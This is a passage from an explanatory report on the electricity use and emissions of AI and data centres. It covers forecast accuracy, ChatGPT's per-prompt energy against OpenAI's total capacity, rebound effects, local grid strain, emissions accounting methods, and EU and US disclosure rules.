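A more recent forecast also looks too high. In its *Electricity 2024* report, the IEA expected data centres and cryptocurrencies together to use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800 TWh. If data centres' electricity use grows by 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. Adding the 160 TWh that the IEA expected cryptocurrencies to use gives about 730 TWh, which is within the range but below the central figure. News reports often quoted only the top of the range, as "more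 than 1,000 TWh".

Forecasts for AI have also been too low. In 2023, de Vries calculated that the AI servers Nvidia might ship in 2027 would use 85–134 TWh a year. AI-focused data centres probably used more than 134 TWh in 2025. His figure excluded cooling and older servers, so the two don't cover quite the same thing, but he presented it as a possible outcome if AI demand stayed very high.

Forecasts can still be too high, partly because of their reliance on lists of planned projects. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting to connect to the grid, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. Developers often apply in several places before choosing one, and the IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share of these projects will go ahead. The IEA's model is less exposed to this problem because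 it counts servers that factories can deliver, but its figures for later years still depend on manufacturers' sales expectations.

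## Why small figures per answer and large totals are both true, and what totals leave out

ChatGPT's text answers probably accounted for between 5% and 25% of the electricity OpenAI used in mid-2025. Training and experiments probably accounted for most of the rest. For AI worldwide, the gap between the electricity used for chatbot answers and the total is even wider, and companies have not published the figures that would explain it. Annual totals don't show where the electricity is used, how much carbon dioxide that use causes or what it replaces.

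### ChatGPT in mid-2025

In July 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, the calculation is:

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 0.85 GWh a day

0.85 GWh ÷ 24 hours = an average draw of 35 MW

A year at that rate would use 0.31 TWh, about a fifth of the estimate for Google Search.

OpenAI had far more capacity than the 35 MW used for ChatGPT prompts. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats OpenAI's figures as year-end values. If capacity grew by a steady percentage each month, it was about 1.1 GW in the middle of 2025. At an average load of 70%, OpenAI would have drawn about 770 MW, and ChatGPT prompts would have been about 5% of the company's electricity use.

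Capacity grew so fast that comparing July's prompts with December's 1.9 GW would make ChatGPT's share look much smaller. OpenAI's 2026 announcement that it had reached 10 GW in the United States is even less suitable, because much of that capacity was probably not yet running. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days.

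### What could fill the gap

The figure of 0.34 Wh may be below the true average, which could explain part of the gap. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimate an average of 0.73 Wh, including networks and spare machines. The table applies two of their estimates to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts: that average and a case that assumes 10% of queries are long.

| Calculation | Electricity per day | Average draw |
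|---|---|---|
| All prompts at 0.34 Wh | 0.85 GWh | 35 MW |
| All prompts at an average of 0.73 Wh | 1.8 GWh | 76 MW |
| The same, with 10% long queries | 4.3 GWh | 177 MW |
| All of OpenAI's capacity, at 70% load | 18 GWh | 770 MW |

The third row is probably high for mid-2025, because the 10% partly reflects use by software developers.

Idle machines can explain only a small part of the gap. In Google's measurement of Gemini, they account for about 10% of the energy per prompt. The Berkeley study's assumptions for 2030 imply a much higher share, because a server that is busy 20% of the time and draws 20% of its full power when idle uses 44% of its electricity while idle. If Altman's figure leaves out idle machines, adding them would raise 35 MW to about 39 MW at Google's share or 64 MW at Berkeley's.

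Training and experiments probably use much more of OpenAI's electricity than ChatGPT's text answers do. In OpenAI's projected budget for 2024, they made up two thirds of computing spending. If their share of electricity was the same in mid-2025, they drew about 510 MW, which left 260 MW for answering requests. ChatGPT's text answers would have used 76–177 MW of that, and OpenAI's other services would have used the remaining 80–180 MW.

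OpenAI's 2025 accounts are consistent with this split, although they measure money, not electricity. The company spent $34 billion that year, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales, marketing and other costs, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe (财联社, 2026), in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. The remaining $9 billion or so probably went mainly on running the services. Research and development therefore cost about twice as much as running the services, but that figure includes researchers' pay, so research and development probably used less than two thirds of the computing.

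The 2.5 billion prompts exclude requests that other companies' software sends directly to OpenAI's models. Calculating the electricity used by those requests would require knowing how many there were, how long they were and which model handled each one. OpenAI also hasn't published how many heavier tasks it handled, such as generating images and videos or doing agentic work. The next table uses the energy figures from earlier sections to show how much of each activity would draw an average of 50 MW.

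| Activity | Energy each | Amount per day that draws 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 0.34 Wh | 3.5 billion |
| Images | 1.2 Wh | 1 billion |
| Long reasoning answers | 3.9 Wh | 310 million |
| Short video clips | 124 Wh | 10 million |
| Days of heavy work with a coding agent | 3,000 Wh | 400,000 |

A billion images a day is unlikely, since that would be two images for every five prompts. But coding agents could reach 50 MW with very few users, so a small number of a company's customers can use as much electricity as hundreds of millions of people asking short questions.

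Some capacity may also have been idle. Friar writes that "at times, capacity leads usage" and at other times usage is ahead. But she also calls computing the scarcest resource in AI and believes that more of it would have brought in customers faster. She was arguing for OpenAI's spending, so she had a reason to stress the shortage. If she is right, large amounts of idle capacity are an unlikely explanation for 2025.

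These calculations show that a company can use 0.34 Wh per answer and still draw hundreds of megawatts. They don't show how OpenAI used the electricity, because the 70% load and the two-thirds share for training are assumptions.

### The IEA's question about planned capacity

The IEA raised the same puzzle for the whole industry in 2026. It calculated that 10 billion AI queries a day use 3.6 TWh a year, which is an average draw of 0.41 GW. Yet leading AI companies are each trying to secure tens of gigawatts of new capacity. The IEA concludes that most of this capacity must be for something other than text answers, such as training, images and video, agents, or business uses that don't appear in public statistics.

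The agency points out that no company that has disclosed its energy per prompt has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses, or how it expects the energy per query to change as agents and reasoning become normal. Without this information, people who plan power stations and grids can't tell whether the companies' plans match likely demand.

Training can't account for the whole gap. The Berkeley researchers assumed that training took about 35% of the power used by US AI servers in 2024. If the same share applied to the roughly 150 TWh that AI-focused data centres used worldwide in 2025, about 98 TWh would remain for inference. That is 27 times the IEA's figure for 10 billion queries a day, and 10 billion is four times the number ChatGPT handled daily in mid-2025.

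Much of the remaining inference probably runs inside services such as search, recommendations and customer support, so a count of prompts would not include it.

Many companies also share the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that the leading AI developers currently don't use much of it. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 was about 8% of 23 GW, de Vries-Gao's upper estimate of AI's power demand worldwide. The true share may be higher, because 23 GW was a maximum.

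Researchers disagree about how much training matters. The IEA says AI's energy consumption has "shifted decisively from training to inference". Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft think the greatest strain on power grids comes from training, the speed of adoption and the concentration of new sites, and they describe inference as a large but manageable load. The two views are partly compatible, because a training run needs a lot of power in one place, while an operator can spread inference over many sites. But Oviedo and colleagues based their conclusion about inference on text queries, and the IEA's list of other uses suggests that text queries are a small part of inference.

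Companies may also be planning more capacity than they will need. The IEA reports growing concern among investors that spending on data centres is running ahead of revenue. Planned capacity is therefore weak evidence of how much electricity AI will use.

### When efficiency raises total use

If the energy per answer halves but the number of answers more than doubles, total electricity use still rises. Economists call the extra use caused by a gain in efficiency "rebound". When rebound is large enough to raise the total, it is called the Jevons paradox, which de Vries warned of in 2023. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

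The paradox occurs only if demand responds strongly to price. If an answer becomes 10% cheaper, the total falls when people ask for 5% more answers but rises when they ask for 20% more. Cheaper electricity alone would have little effect on the price of an answer, because chips cost much more than the power they use. But most improvements that save electricity also let each chip produce more answers, which can lower the price substantially.

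AI's electricity use has grown despite large gains in efficiency. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to answering the same kinds of request as before, the number of requests would have had to rise at least 15-fold. The main AI companies reported only a threefold rise in users. The rest of the growth must have come from people using AI more often or for more demanding tasks, or from training and other uses.

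None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth, because models also became more capable, more people heard of them, and companies added them to existing products. To measure rebound, a researcher would need to know how much people would have used AI if its efficiency had not improved.

OpenAI's figures come closer to showing what a company does with its efficiency gains. In each year from 2023 to 2025, it had about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt of capacity. Energy per answer fell over those years, but OpenAI didn't need less capacity for each dollar it earned. It may have used the savings for longer answers, free users and research, or passed them on in lower prices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year and its power capacity threefold, so OpenAI used better chips to do more computing rather than to cut its electricity use.

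When chips are scarce and customers are waiting for capacity, using less computing time per answer frees chips for other work, so the data centre is likely to keep drawing about the same power. Total electricity use then depends mainly on how many chips manufacturers deliver. Efficiency raises the total further only if it leads companies to build more sites than they otherwise would.

According to the IEA, competition and users' expectations also push companies to supply more capable models than many tasks need. However, the extra use that efficiency encourages, known as rebound, did not cancel the efficiency savings that data centres made between 2010 and 2018. Rising AI electricity use is therefore not inevitable, although the IEA expects it to continue in the near term.

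### What AI use replaces

A total for AI counts all the electricity AI uses, including electricity that would otherwise have gone to something else. The net effect on electricity use depends on what people would have done without AI. The table shows four cases for a single question, using 0.34 Wh for an AI answer and 0.3 Wh for a search.

| What the person does | Change in electricity |
|---|---|
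| Asks a chatbot instead of making one search | +0.04 Wh |
| Asks a chatbot instead of making three searches | −0.56 Wh |
| Asks a chatbot, then makes the same search anyway | +0.34 Wh |
| Asks something they would never have searched for | +0.34 Wh |

Nobody has published good data on how common each case is. The recent growth in Google searches suggests that chatbots are adding to searches more than replacing them, although searches might have grown even faster without chatbots.

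AI can also replace other computing, such as a long simulation that a model approximates in seconds. A fair comparison would include the electricity for training the model and for any extra simulations people run because each one now takes so little time. When AI replaces human work, as coding agents can, it usually saves little electricity.

Larger savings may come from outside data centres. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, or 3% of the world's final energy use. The saving includes fuel as well as electricity, and depends on companies overcoming obstacles such as a lack of digital skills. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

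Neither estimate is a good basis for judging the electricity used by a chatbot answer, because a system that adjusts a factory's furnaces can save energy whether or not anybody uses ChatGPT.

### Average and added electricity

The average energy per answer is the service's total energy use divided by the number of answers. The added energy is how much that total changes when somebody asks one more question. One can be several times the other, because much of the power a server draws doesn't depend on how many people are using it.

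In server tests by Luo and colleagues, when requests rose from one to 16 a second, power rose by 190 watts and output by 1,093 tokens a second. The extra tokens therefore took about 0.17 joules each, while the average for all tokens at the higher rate was 0.92 joules. For a 500-token answer, the added energy was 0.024 Wh and the average was 0.13 Wh.

Google's 0.3 Wh per search also includes a share of the electricity used to build the index, which Google would build even if one person made one search fewer. Replacing one search with a chatbot question therefore saves less than 0.3 Wh of search electricity that day.

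The short-term figure is misleading for large changes in use. If millions of people ask more questions every day, the operator eventually buys more servers, which draw power even when idle and need cooling. Higher demand may also justify training another model. The average is therefore a better guide to how much electricity use long-term growth will add, though it may still be too low if it excludes training.

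### Local concentration

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but 20–30% of the electricity in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster. The IEA defines a cluster as a group of sites with at least 500 MW of capacity within 100 km. Clusters hold about 60% of the world's data-centre capacity today, and would hold more than 70% if companies built everything they have announced.

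Data centres are also unevenly spread across countries. The IEA notes that 60% of the world's people live in countries with only 9% of data-centre capacity. Latitude Media, reporting on an earlier IEA outlook, attributes the clustering to cheap electricity, fibre-optic networks and cool climates.

A small share of world electricity can overwhelm a local grid. In the Canadian province of Alberta, data-centre developers asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator temporarily limited these connections to 1.2 GW.

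According to the IEA, new data centres can raise other customers' electricity prices where supply is scarce and the grid needs new power stations and lines. Where there is spare supply, they can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more electricity. The effect on bills also depends on the rules about who pays for new equipment. Local opposition now constrains construction, and in the second quarter of 2025 it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion.

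### Location-based and market-based emissions

The same amount of electricity can cause very different emissions depending on how it was generated. Companies report emissions in three groups. Scope 1 covers fuel they burn themselves, Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat they buy, and Scope 3 covers suppliers and other indirect sources.

Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based method gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys through contracts and certificates, even though its computers draw on the same grid as everyone else's.

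For 2025, Alphabet reported emissions of 15.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent under the location-based method and 2.8 million under the market-based method. Both figures cover the same electricity, and Ernst & Young reviewed both. The gap between them varies greatly by region.

| Region | Location-based | Market-based | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 million tonnes | 0.78 million tonnes | 93% |
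| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 million | 0.13 million | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 million | 0.01 million | 89% |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 million | 1.88 million | 16% |
| World | 15.15 million | 2.82 million | 81% |

Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of Alphabet's location-based emissions but 67% of its market-based emissions, because the company's clean-energy purchases cover much less of its electricity use there than elsewhere.

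Alphabet also says it bought enough renewable electricity to match 100% of its consumption. It calculates this percentage from worldwide totals for the whole year, so surplus solar power in one country can count towards the 100% while a data centre elsewhere runs on coal or gas at night. This probably explains why Alphabet still has 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions.

Supporters of market-based figures can point out that the contracts help pay for new power plants. The IEA says technology companies signed about 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. But a certificate may come from a plant that would have run anyway. Outside Europe, two customers may count the same clean electricity, because nobody publishes complete data on what remains in the grid after other buyers have claimed their share.

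The location-based figure is better for comparing the electricity of two services, since it doesn't depend on what their owners bought. Neither method measures the emissions that an extra data centre causes. Those emissions depend on which power plants increase their output to supply it, and these often burn gas.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between a search and an AI answer. In 2009 Google put a search at 0.2 g of CO2, and Elsworth and colleagues put the median Gemini prompt at 0.03 g. By these figures, a search causes almost seven times the emissions of an AI answer, even though their energy figures are similar, at 0.3 Wh for the search and 0.24 Wh for the prompt. The prompt's emissions figure uses the market-based rate for 2024, 94 g per kilowatt-hour. At the location-based rate of 345 g, the prompt's electricity alone would cause 0.083 g, and a search that used 0.3 Wh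 would cause 0.10 g.

Most of the 44-fold fall in emissions per Gemini prompt between May 2024 and May 2025 came from a 33-fold fall in energy use per prompt, but clean-energy purchases also explain part of it. Google's market-based emissions rate, which counts these purchases, fell by 30% between 2023 and 2024, from 135 to 94 g per kilowatt-hour, while its location-based rate fell by only 6%, from 366 to 345 g.

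### Manufacturing and water

Electricity totals leave out the energy that suppliers use to make chips and servers and construct buildings. Alphabet's emissions from capital goods, which include all three, were nearly 9 million tonnes in 2025. That is over three times its market-based emissions from electricity and about 60% of the location-based figure. The 9 million tonnes also include a small amount from customers' use of Google devices, which Alphabet doesn't report separately.

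Elsworth and colleagues attribute about 0.010 g of the 0.03 g emitted per Gemini prompt to making the hardware and to Google's direct emissions. This is about a third of the total under market-based accounting for electricity, but about a tenth under location-based accounting. As companies buy more clean power, manufacturing will make up a larger share of the emissions they report.

Many data centres also evaporate water to remove heat. Alphabet consumed 10.9 billion US gallons of water in 2025, or about 41 billion litres. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median Gemini prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. That figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use to generate its electricity.

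Water use mainly affects the area the water is taken from, so the worldwide total is a poor guide to the harm. Google says it will use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce. Air cooling generally needs more electricity than water cooling, so saving water this way can raise a data centre's electricity use.

### Disclosure rules in the EU and the United States

The main disclosure rules in the EU and the United States would supply only part of the missing data. None requires companies to publish the average energy used per request, the number of requests or how they divide their capacity between training and inference.

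The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report to a European database each year. They must report how much electricity and water they use, how much electricity reaches the computers, and how much renewable energy they use. The European Commission publishes totals for countries and keeps most figures for individual sites confidential. The reports don't separate AI from other computing, so they can improve estimates for data centres as a whole but can't show AI's share.

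The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record a model's known or estimated energy use and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. They don't have to publish it. A voluntary code of practice provides a form on which developers report training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report the amount of arithmetic in a test task, which isn't enough to calculate the electricity use of a working service.

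US federal law has not required operators to publish the electricity use of each data centre, which is one reason researchers rely on shipment data, permits and satellite images. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, adopted a rule that would have made many large listed companies report their direct emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2) when these mattered to investors. It suspended the rule during lawsuits and stopped defending it in 2025.

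California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, covers both listed and unlisted companies. As passed in 2023, it requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in annual revenue to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. OpenAI's revenue is well above that threshold, but the law requires companies to report emissions, not electricity use. OpenAI also rents most of its computers, so much of the emissions from powering them may be included in its Scope 3 figures, together with emissions from manufacturing and everything else it buys.
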